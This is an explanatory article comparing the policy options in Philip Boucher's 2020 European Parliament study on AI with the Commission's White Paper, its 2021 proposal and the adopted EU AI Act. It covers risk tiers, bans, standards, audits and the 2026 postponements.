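# Policy options for governing AI in Philip Boucher's 2020 study for the European Parliament

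## The study and the two Commission documents

Philip Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) is a study for the Members and staff of the European Parliament. It explains how artificial intelligence (AI) works and why it matters. Its fourth and longest chapter lists more than 100 measures that governments, companies, engineers and schools could take in response to AI. Boucher was an analyst in the Scientific Foresight Unit, the part of the Parliament's research service that works for its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA).

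The study appeared in June 2020, while the European Union was deciding whether to write a law on AI. In February that year, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had asked the public for views on a set of policy options. In April 2021, the Commission proposed a law. The Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, amended it and adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act. Comparing the study with the two Commission documents shows which of the study's options EU lawmakers took up, and in what form.

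### Background material, without recommendations

The Parliament published the study as background material, with a disclaimer that the author alone is responsible for the content and that no opinion in it represents the Parliament's position. Boucher writes at the start of chapter 4 that the measures are "not presented as a consolidated set of recommendations" but as a range of options that policymakers could adapt to particular uses of AI.

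Boucher's study lists policy options without necessarily endorsing them. It includes moratoriums on some uses of AI, for example, but this does not show that Boucher supports them. Some entries include arguments against the option. Under the heading "(Do not) make AI agents liable", Boucher describes the idea of holding a robot legally liable for damage, then points out that somebody would still have to supply the robot with money to pay its victims. He also warns that removing labels such as gender from training data may only hide a bias.

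He does take a view in the short closing chapter, where he draws five conclusions:

- Language matters. The term "AI" covers so many technologies that it has become an obstacle to useful debate.
- Algorithms are subjective. Machine-learning systems, which find their own rules in data, pick up a society's biases along with everything else. The only definitive cure is a less biased and less unequal society.
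- AI is not an end in itself. Developers could start from problems that people have, instead of perfecting a technology and then hunting for a profitable use.
- AI might fall short of its promises. The best-known applications brought small gains in efficiency or convenience, while people could already feel the effects on jobs and privacy. Boucher suggests more modest claims and more ambitious aims.
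- Europe needs to run its own AI race, with a say for citizens, a market that includes smaller firms, and safeguards that keep AI in line with European values and law.

The remark about small gains describes the products of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The last conclusion is slightly at odds with chapter 4, where Boucher warns against calling AI development a race because the word implies a single finish line and a single winner. Presumably, running a race of one's own avoids this problem. None of the five conclusions specifies which legal instrument to use or which authority should enforce it.

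Academic literature has cited the study to some extent, but has not debated its proposals. *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (Ulnicane, 2022), a history of EU AI policy, cites it once for the distinction between narrow and general AI and once among the many reports that contributed to the discussion, without assessing its measures.

### How the catalogue is built

Chapter 4 groups its options into three families, each with seven themes. Boucher puts the total at "over 100", and 114 measures have their own heading.

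| Family | Themes | Headed measures | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and economic | 7 | 45 | Protect whistleblowers who reveal illegal or unethical uses of data |
| Technological | 7 | 28 | Have programmers comment their code so that auditors can follow it |
| Societal and ethical | 7 | 41 | Teach programming earlier and for longer at school |
| Total | 21 | 114 | |

This count is of headings, and there are fewer separate ideas. Moratoriums appear as both a regulatory and an ethical option. Open standards that would let people change social media platforms without losing their contacts are listed as both a competition measure and a technological one. Other headings, such as "Choose metaphors carefully", are closer to advice than to policy.

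The families also overlap, and Boucher concedes that many technological options would need regulation to take effect. One entry in the technological family is the risk-based approach, which imposes stricter legal duties on uses of AI that pose greater risk. This approach later became the basis of EU law on AI. The study covers it in one paragraph, between entries on limiting AI in fields such as policing and on the vulnerability of networks.

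### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The documents follow one another in this order:

- On 19 February 2020 the Commission published the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document, and took comments on it until 14 June.
- In June 2020 the Parliament's research service published Boucher's study.
- On 21 April 2021 the Commission issued its draft of the AI Act, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.
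- In 2024 the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

The White Paper has two halves. The "ecosystem of excellence" covers the European Commission's plans for research centres, skills, investment and the use of AI by smaller firms and public services. The "ecosystem of trust" is a future legal framework. The 2021 proposal, a draft law on product safety and fundamental rights, carries out only the second half. The Commission addressed the first half in a revised plan for coordination with the member states, presented in the same package. Much of Boucher's catalogue concerns education, funding and public debate. The omission of such measures from the draft law does not mean the Commission rejected them.

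The study came after the White Paper. EPTA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a project record kept by a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, dates the work from March to June 2020, and Boucher cites the White Paper in the entry on the risk-based approach. Where the two agree, Boucher may simply have borrowed from the White Paper. Similarities between the study and the 2021 proposal are also weak evidence that the study influenced the proposal, because the European Commission's explanatory memorandum credits its public consultation, its expert group and several resolutions of the Parliament.

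### Three choices that come before any measure

Boucher raises three general questions before turning to individual measures. Should legislators write rules specifically for AI, or apply and update tech-neutral law, which covers an activity whether or not it involves AI? Should they set up new institutions or rely on existing ones? And who should make the rules: national governments, the EU, international bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations, or the AI industry itself?

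Boucher answers none of these questions outright, writing that each approach has advantages and disadvantages and that the balance depends on the specific challenge and the broader picture. The only position he resists is the common view that regulating AI would hamper innovation. He argues that technology policy often supports innovation, and that a decision to do nothing should be as deliberate as a decision to act.

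The Commission firmly favoured common European rules, though it left most of the enforcement to national authorities. Its White Paper noted that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation according to risk, Denmark had launched a prototype Data Ethics Seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification system. With member states already acting separately, a company selling across the EU might soon face a different regime in each country.

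### A law for AI, or better laws for everything

The choice between AI-specific and tech-neutral law was harder. The White Paper contains much of the case for tech-neutral law. EU rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already bind those who build and use AI. An employer who discriminates breaks the law with or without an algorithm, and the European Commission acknowledged that people expect the same protection in both cases. Tech-neutral law also doesn't need a definition of AI, which could go out of date as the technology changes. Its weakness is that it is vague about particular uses of AI. Boucher notes that tech-neutral laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) need guidance on what they mean for deepfakes or facial recognition.

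The argument for a special law begins with enforcement. Many AI systems are opaque, so a person whom one of them has treated unlawfully may be unable to show how it reached its decision, and an inspector may be no better placed. The European Commission added several gaps in the law on product safety:

- General safety law covers products and not services, and it is unclear how far it covers software sold on its own.
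- The law looks mainly at risks present when a product goes on sale, while software updates and continued learning can create new ones afterwards.
- Responsibility becomes uncertain when somebody other than the producer adds AI to a product later.

The argument about opacity is stronger than the one about gaps in safety law. Opacity is a distinctive feature of much machine learning, whereas the gaps in safety law are mostly problems of software in general. One of the Commission's examples is a children's smartwatch with such poor security that a stranger could use it to reach the child. This problem doesn't depend on AI, and better tech-neutral safety law could deal with it.

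In 2020 the Commission tentatively combined elements of both approaches. It would adjust existing laws where necessary, and it said that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed" as well. Its consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, supported this position. The Commission reported that a large majority of respondents thought the law had gaps or new legislation was necessary. Several warned of duplication and conflicting obligations, and many stressed that the framework should be technology-neutral and proportionate.

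### The options of 2021

Before proposing the law the Commission had to carry out an impact assessment, a comparison of the likely effects of different policies. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a substantially revised one in March 2021. Besides doing nothing new, the European Commission compared these options:

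- Option 1 was a voluntary label. Companies could choose to join, and the rules would bind them once they had.
- Option 2 was a sector-by-sector approach, with new or revised laws for particular problems such as recruitment software or deepfakes.
- Option 3 was a single law for all sectors, with binding requirements for high-risk systems only.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class.
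- Option 4 was a single law with binding requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk.

The Commission chose option 3+. A voluntary label would not have bound companies that declined to join, including those with the most dangerous products. Sectoral laws could have fitted each use closely, but they might have defined AI differently and imposed inconsistent duties on the same system, and passing them all could have taken many years. Option 4 offered the widest protection at by far the highest cost, much of it for systems that posed little or no risk. The Commission argued that option 3+ would keep compliance costs low, because its duties would apply only where serious harm was likely, and would leave member states no reason to pass their own laws.

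That reasoning is persuasive against options 1 and 4. It is less conclusive on the older question of whether AI needed its own law, because none of the options was a general overhaul of tech-neutral law. Option 2 came closest, but the Commission still meant it to consist of rules aimed at AI within each sector. Reviews of the tech-neutral directives on machinery and general product safety were going ahead in any case, so the Commission counted them as part of the baseline.

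The 2021 proposal adds requirements to existing law. The GDPR and the rules against discrimination continue to apply. For AI in machinery, toys or medical devices, the new requirements become part of the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale.

### What counts as AI

A special law on AI requires deciding first whether a program is AI, unlike tech-neutral law, because none of its duties apply to systems outside its definition. In the White Paper, the European Commission required the definition to be both flexible enough for technical progress and precise enough for legal certainty, two demands that conflict. Most respondents to the consultation wanted a narrow and precise definition.

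Boucher adopts the Commission's 2018 definition, under which a system is AI if it behaves intelligently, meaning that it examines its surroundings and acts on what it finds, with some autonomy, to achieve particular goals. The definition isn't limited to any one technique, so it includes expert systems, in which a programmer writes out a human specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, as well as machine learning.

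Boucher adopts the term "AI" in the study but advises specialists to use narrower phrases, such as "machine learning tools for medical diagnostics", and to keep "AI" for public discussion. He had already complained in *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019) that one word covered both tools for the early diagnosis of cancer and imaginary self-replicating robots. His advice is sound for a debate, but a legislator who has chosen a single law for AI cannot follow it fully, because the law needs one term for everything it covers.

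The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems; and statistical methods, search and optimisation. The European Commission wanted the definition itself to be as technology-neutral as possible, and planned to update the list as techniques changed.

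Read literally, the list covered much ordinary software. This breadth did less harm than it might have, because most of the duties applied only to specified high-risk uses. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), calls this combination of a broad definition with defined categories and use cases a "hybrid approach". Those categories come fairly close to the specific language Boucher had asked for. A company screening job applicants, for example, had to look up recruitment to find its duties, because it could learn little about them from the word "AI" alone.

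The Parliament and the Council dropped the list of techniques. The AI Act as adopted defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the requirement to infer excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people alone.

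Boucher describes a program that calculates a person's tax from rules that tax experts and programmers wrote together. The study treats it as AI, and the 2021 list covered it as an expert system. Under the adopted definition, it most likely falls outside the law if it only applies the rules it was given. People can read those rules and check the result, so the argument from opacity never applied to it.

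## Deciding which uses of AI to restrict

A program that meets the definition of AI may still be harmless, so lawmakers have to decide which uses to restrict and how severely. Boucher writes that limiting AI in medicine or the courts could prevent mistakes and build public confidence, but could also be a strategic error if the fears behind the limits prove unjustified. Even in hindsight, it is not always clear what a society lost by restricting AI.

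### Six tools

Boucher's catalogue includes six tools for restricting AI, spread over three of its themes:

- The precautionary principle changes who has to prove what. Normally a regulator must show that something is dangerous before restricting it. Under this principle, those who want to use it must show that it is safe. Boucher's example is autonomous vehicles in crowded areas.
- Under the risk-based approach, lawmakers sort uses of AI by risk, attach burdens such as impact assessments to the high-risk ones, and may suspend or ban those whose risk is unacceptable.
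- An impact assessment is an independent study of an application's social, economic, environmental and health effects, including who gains and who loses. Governments could demand one before public bodies use a system. It supplies evidence and forbids nothing by itself.
- A moratorium forbids a technology or a use of it, either permanently or until people understand its effects better.
- Limits on pace let work continue, but slowly. They can apply to the spread of existing AI or to the development of new capabilities.
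- A sandbox is a limited place and period in which developers may test a risky application that could do much public good. It suits ideas that still need a trial under real conditions, or a change in the law that governments are not ready to make.

Sorting uses by risk requires an estimate of the risk, while the precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody has a good one. If governments applied the principle to everything, they would stop most new products, because hardly anyone can prove that a product is free of danger. Boucher therefore confines it to specific developments that present serious risks. Sandboxes give developers who must prove that a system is safe somewhere to collect the evidence.

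### When a ban can work

Boucher gives two examples of moratoriums. One is a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces, which policymakers discussed before the White Paper appeared. The other is a permanent ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which states have been debating at the United Nations.

Boucher considers a ban within one jurisdiction relatively straightforward to establish and enforce, but international bans face diplomatic and geopolitical difficulties. If the limits are too strong, some developers may "go underground", and a ban in one country leaves them free to move to another. A ban also has to come early, because once many people have a risky tool, as with deepfakes, banning it may no longer work and governments will need other responses.

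These objections are much stronger against some bans than others. A ban on generating deepfakes has to apply to everyone with a computer, whereas a ban on police use of facial recognition applies to a small number of public bodies, which cannot easily operate in secret or move abroad.

### The White Paper's two criteria

The European Commission adopted the risk-based approach in its White Paper, with two classes: high-risk applications and everything else. An application would normally be high-risk only if it met both of these criteria:

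- It belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely. The law would list all such sectors. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts.
- The particular use was also likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death, serious damage or a legal effect on somebody's rights.

Appointment scheduling in a hospital meets the first criterion, since healthcare is a risky sector, but it fails the second because a flaw in the booking system will not normally do enough harm to justify a special law.

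The Commission made two exceptions, which would be high-risk in any sector. One was recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights. The other was remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Remote biometric identification means identifying several people at a distance in a public place by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database.

The exception for recruitment shows a weakness of restricting AI by sector. Employers in every sector hire people, so a list of risky sectors might have covered hiring software in a hospital but not the same software in a supermarket.

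The White Paper had no category of banned uses. The Commission promised a broad European debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify remote biometric identification in public places.

### The tiers of the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed four tiers in 2021:

- Banned practices. These were harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places. Police could still use such identification to search for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious cases. They needed permission from a court or an independent authority, and a national law allowing the practice.
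- High-risk uses. One group was AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where the AI was a safety component or was itself the product, and where the law already required an outside body to check the product before sale. The other was a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and justice.
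- Uses with transparency duties. People had to know when they were dealing with a chatbot, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by bodily features, and when a realistic image or recording was a deepfake. A high-risk system could carry these duties as well.
- Everything else, which faced no new duties. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short summary of the draft, gives spam filters as an example.

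Dropping the sector test moved much of the judgement about risk from companies to lawmakers. A healthcare company would have had to decide under the White Paper whether its particular use of AI was likely to cause significant harm, but under the 2021 proposal it would check whether that use was on a list. The list included recruitment, which the White Paper had treated as an exception, and private credit scoring, which belonged to none of the White Paper's example sectors.

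The change meant that some dangerous uses could go uncovered. Suppose that a hospital's scheduling software starts to rank patients by urgency. The White Paper's second criterion would probably have covered it, because a wrong ranking could kill somebody. The 2021 list covered the dispatch of emergency services, and the product rules covered some medical devices, but software that ranked a waiting list could fall outside both.

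The AI Act as adopted partly restored the second criterion. A company with a listed system can avoid the high-risk duties if it documents that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

### Evidence before use

The high-risk tier was partly precautionary, because the provider had to show that a system met the requirements before selling it, and had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. These duties were narrower than Boucher's impact assessment, which would be independent and would cover wider effects on society. The Parliament and the Council came closer to his option by requiring public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems.

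The Commission also took up sandboxes, but for a different purpose. Boucher's version could test applications that the law did not yet allow. In the 2021 version, authorities supervised the development of a system for a limited time to help it comply with the law. Participants remained liable for any harm to others, and the authorities had to suspend the work if they found a significant risk that could not be reduced. The main relaxation allowed developers to reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions, if the system served an important public interest such as health.

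### Five cases

The three documents treat the same uses of AI differently.

| Use | The study | The White Paper | The 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduling | Little reason to restrict it under a risk-based approach | Not high-risk | Not on the list, so no new duties |
| Recruitment software | Might always be high-risk | High-risk in every sector | High-risk |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Acceptable | Not remote identification, so not high-risk | Not on the list, so no new duties |
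| Identifying faces in a crowd | Unacceptable to critics; a moratorium is an option | High-risk in every sector | Ban on real-time police use, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| Reading emotions from faces | Avoid it | No rule of its own; depends on the sector and use | Duty to tell people; high-risk for police and border authorities |

All three distinguish unlocking a phone from searching a crowd, although both use facial recognition. The phone compares one face with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity. A crowd system compares many faces with a database, usually without the people it scans knowing.

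The documents differ most over emotion recognition. Boucher objects that the technology falsely assumes people's feelings can be deduced from standard facial cues without knowing the context. He compares such tools to eugenics, because they can give biased decisions a baseless appearance of objectivity. A duty to inform people does not answer this objection, since knowing about the technology does not make its readings more reliable. The Parliament and the Council went further than the Commission and banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

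### What 99.99% accuracy means in a crowd

Boucher warns that a tool for spotting suspects in busy public places would produce dozens of false alarms a day even if it were 99.99% accurate. If cameras scanned 500,000 people a day and the tool wrongly flagged 0.01% of the innocent ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms. If ten real suspects also passed the cameras and the tool caught them all, 50 of the 60 people it flagged would be innocent.

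The proportion of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on how rare suspects are. With one suspect in the crowd, 50 of the 51 people flagged would be innocent. With ten suspects, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.002%, or one person in 50,000, for half of the people flagged to be real suspects.

These figures alone are not enough to decide whether to ban the technology. Fifty brief checks a day might be acceptable in exchange for finding ten dangerous people, and the 2021 proposal required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. But confirming matches does not help the other 499,940 people whose faces the cameras scanned. Even a more accurate tool could affect them because, as Boucher notes, merely knowing such systems exist can damage people's sense of anonymity and discourage them from using their freedoms.

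### The weakness of a list

A list can include only the uses that its drafters thought of. The Commission chose systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. It could add others later, but only if they fell within the eight areas and were at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation, and the AI Act itself took three years to pass. Until new legislation passed, the developer might have no more duties under the act than the developer of a low-risk system such as a spam filter.

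Existing law still covers systems that are not on a list, and the Commission described general product safety law as a "safety net". A general test, such as whether a use is likely to cause significant harm, covers new uses immediately, but it has a serious drawback because the company selling the system applies it first and has an interest in a favourable result. A list is easier for small firms to follow and for inspectors to enforce.

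This defence works well for uses that resemble those already on the list, but less well for a technology with no particular use.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, screen job applicants or write software. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. It classified a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a model offered for no specific purpose would generally have fallen outside the high-risk list.

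The Commission foresaw that companies would build on each other's work, and it required the technical documentation to describe any pre-trained systems from third parties. But most duties fell on the provider of the finished system. A small firm selling recruitment software built on another company's model could have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen.

The Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

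Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 calculations.

The rules on particular uses still apply to whatever other companies build. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's duties if it adapts somebody else's system to a high-risk use.

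### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. In 2026 the EU amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Mills (2026) gives the new dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans | In force since 2 February 2025 |
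| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Start in August 2028, a year later than planned |

The bans now in force go beyond those proposed in 2021. Besides emotion recognition at work and in schools, they cover building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and using profiling alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime. The ban on social scoring covers private companies too. The ban on real-time identification by police still has exceptions.

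The 2026 amendments also expanded the restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the ALFIE research project. Boucher used deepfakes as his example of a technology that may be too widespread to ban, so these restrictions will test his warning.

None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. All three documents from 2020 and 2021 singled out recruitment software, but a company that sells it in the EU still has to follow only existing laws and the other parts of the Act. The postponed duties include assessing effects on fundamental rights.

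Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay the rules. The second point is largely right about the substance of the high-risk rules, since Mills reports that the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged for the eight areas. But the amendments also simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE.

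### Slowing the development of new capabilities

The AI Act does not limit how quickly companies may make AI more capable, but Boucher's 2020 study includes this as an option. Governments could restrict research to incremental advances, giving the public and experts time to judge whether a new capability was unacceptable or dangerous. Boucher also mentions the argument that a slow rise to superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, would be easier to manage than a sudden one, though he regards such systems as speculative.

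A limit of this kind needs a way to measure progress, but Boucher doesn't define what counts as an incremental advance. Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, could be one measure, but it would capture only part of what makes a model capable.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If this training makes a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text, a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more capable.

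The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations is an imperfect measure of capability too, but crossing it only triggers duties such as testing and reporting. A limit on development itself would need a more reliable measure.

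## Ethics frameworks, standards, audits and liability

Most uses of AI would stay legal under any of these restrictions, so lawmakers also have to decide how to influence the companies that build and run AI systems. Boucher lists options ranging from voluntary principles to a duty to compensate victims. The table puts them roughly in order of how binding they are.

| Option | What it is | Who checks | What follows a breach |
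|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | General statements of what AI should respect, such as human dignity | Usually nobody outside the company | Bad publicity at most |
| Professional codes | Rules of conduct for the people who build AI | A professional body, if one exists | Possible loss of membership |
| Labels | A mark for products that meet certain conditions | Whoever runs the scheme | Loss of the label |
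| Harmonised standards | Technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request | The maker or an outside body | The maker must show in some other way that it meets the law |
| Audits | Inspections of a system, its data and its records | An authority or an independent auditor | Orders and fines, if a law provides for them |
| Liability | A duty to pay for damage | A court, after the damage | Compensation |

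### Why agreement on ethics is fragile

Companies, governments and researchers had published a great many ethics guidelines for AI by 2020, and some observers took their similarity as a hopeful sign. Boucher is more doubtful, for these reasons:

1. Almost everybody accepts broad principles such as justice and human dignity, partly because people can interpret them as they like.
2. A principle has little effect until somebody turns it into specific requirements. These will count against some products and practices, and people who agreed on the principle may then disagree.
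3. While the requirements are voluntary, nobody can enforce them, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's code makes any difference. A company that keeps to its code may also lose business to rivals that have none.
4. A law would solve this problem, but it needs even more specific wording, as well as penalties. With more at stake, agreement becomes harder still.

Even if everyone agrees that recruitment software should be fair, a binding rule has to specify what fairness means. One employer might think the software must ignore applicants' sex, while another might think it must shortlist men and women at equal rates.

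Boucher suggests talking less about AI ethics and more about rights, which already have legal force. The main advantage of rights is that a court can settle a dispute about them even if the parties never agree. Rights are still vague, since "non-discrimination" is hardly more precise than "fairness". The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, which a company can cite against restrictions.

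Consensus is also less necessary than the argument implies, because a law needs only a majority. The EU adopted a law on AI four years after the study appeared.

### Ethicists and professional codes

Companies could employ ethicists in their development teams, but Boucher warns that this may be "ethics washing", where a company uses ethicists to protect its reputation. The ethicists may then influence only changes that cost the company nothing. To make a difference, they need technical knowledge, support from management and a real place in the team.

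Another option is to place obligations on developers. Boucher suggests that they may one day have duties of care like those of doctors, and could join professional bodies or swear an oath similar to the Hippocratic Oath. Publicly funded research may need approval from an ethics board, but much of the most advanced work takes place in companies without such boards.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to practise. Expulsion from a professional body would do a programmer little harm unless employers required membership. The nearest equivalent in the European Commission's White Paper was a suggestion to turn an ethics checklist into an indicative curriculum for developers.

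### From seven requirements to a law

The checklist came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 experts that the European Commission set up in 2018. The group's April 2019 guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. More than 350 organisations then tested the checklist. The Commission concluded that existing law reflected some of the requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

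| Requirement of 2019 | White Paper, for high-risk AI | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight, in a form that suits the use | Binding for high-risk AI |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack | Binding for high-risk AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Duties on training data, alongside the GDPR | Binding for high-risk AI, alongside the GDPR |
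| Transparency | Information on what a system can and cannot do | Binding for high-risk AI, with some duties for other systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Data quality binding for high-risk AI; accessibility and diverse development teams voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No specific duty | Environmental sustainability voluntary |
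| Accountability | Records, and a check before sale | Binding for high-risk AI |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal acknowledges that the binding requirements derive from the group's guidelines and that many diligent companies already met these requirements as normal practice. If so, the law mainly affected their less careful competitors, which answers Boucher's worry that good behaviour might put a company at a disadvantage.

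The aims that stayed voluntary were mostly those furthest from product safety. The AI Act as adopted made one small part of them binding by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume.

### Labels, CE marking and codes of conduct

A label could identify AI that an independent auditor has examined, that researchers and journalists can inspect, or that meets particular ethics guidelines. Boucher notes that labels work only if consumers understand them, trust them and use them when choosing products. Public authorities could help by requiring labels on the AI they buy.

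In its White Paper, the European Commission considered a voluntary label for AI outside the high-risk class. As with the label-only option of 2021, the scheme would bind only the companies that joined. They would have to meet either the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the scheme.

The 2021 proposal contained no such label. High-risk systems would have to carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods to show that they meet EU law. The Commission and member states would encourage voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.

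Neither serves the same purpose as a quality label. A CE mark cannot help a hospital choose the better of two high-risk systems, because both must carry it. In most of the listed areas, the mark would also rest on the maker's own check. A buyer could tell that an outside body had been involved only from the identification number after the mark.

The codes of conduct were weaker than the label proposed in the White Paper because a single company could write its own code, and the proposal set no fine for breaking it. Consumer law offers a partial remedy, since a trader that publicly commits to a code and then ignores it may be misleading its customers.

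### How harmonised standards work

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but engineers need something more precise. Harmonised standards are meant to supply it. The procedure, which the European Commission outlined in a reply to the European Ombudsman, has these steps:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard.
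2. A technical committee drafts it. For AI, this is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21.
3. The Commission reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A company may ignore the standard and show that it complies in some other way. Under the 2021 proposal, following the standard was not a complete defence, because authorities could act against a system that met every requirement but still endangered people. If standards were missing or inadequate, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", and a company that departed from them had to justify its solution as at least equivalent.

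European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

One standard, EN 18286, was ready by October 2026. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a provider of AI makes sure it meets the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the AI Act and part of a broader set. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A company that follows it will still need another way to show that its training data are good enough. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.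 It points companies to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

Standards also raise a question of legitimacy, because deciding how to measure unfair bias is partly a political choice. Some of the disagreement that Boucher expected has therefore moved into a technical committee, JTC 21. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, objected that the committee's members and minutes were not public and that large technology companies dominated its work.

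The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). She still saw room for improvement, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

### The right to know

Boucher suggests that consumers could have a right to know when they are dealing with AI or when an algorithm is making a decision about them. This right could also cover cases where remote workers secretly perform a service that a company advertises as AI.

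The White Paper had already suggested the duty, now in force, to disclose chatbots unless the use of AI is obvious. Clancy (2026) pointed out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay to the high-risk rules did not exempt banks from this duty. From December 2027, organisations must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

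None of these rules deals with hidden human labour. General consumer law against false advertising is the more likely remedy.

### Human review

Human review, as Boucher describes it, means that a person can examine an algorithm's decision and possibly reverse it. In the White Paper, the European Commission used the broader idea of human oversight, and gave four examples:

- A person approves the decision before it takes effect, as when an authority refuses social security benefits.
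- The decision takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application.
- A person monitors the system and can stop it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, so that the car stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

Only the first two involve human review of an individual decision. The 2021 proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them, but it did not create a new right of appeal for people turned down by a system.

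Someone who wants to contest a decision made with AI has to rely mainly on the GDPR. It already allows people to contest a decision and demand human intervention if the decision was fully automated and had legal or similarly serious effects. This right may not apply if an official formally takes the decision after reading a computer's recommendation. In some of these cases, the AI Act as adopted adds a right to an explanation of the system's role, but not to a new decision. The right to an explanation covers most of the listed high-risk uses, so in practice it depends on rules that start in December 2027.

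### Audits and makers' own checks

Boucher bases the case for mandatory audits on the car emissions scandal, in which software recognised official tests and reduced pollution only during them. Testing a finished product may not reveal such a trick, so auditors sometimes need access to the product's inner workings. Governments could audit companies under suspicion, or some or all of the algorithms in high-risk uses. A milder option is to make consent to audits a condition for using public data.

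In the White Paper, the European Commission wanted a conformity assessment before any high-risk system went on sale, possibly including checks of the algorithm and its training data. It favoured independent testing, which it said would increase trust and ensure objectivity. Systems that continued to learn might need repeated checks.

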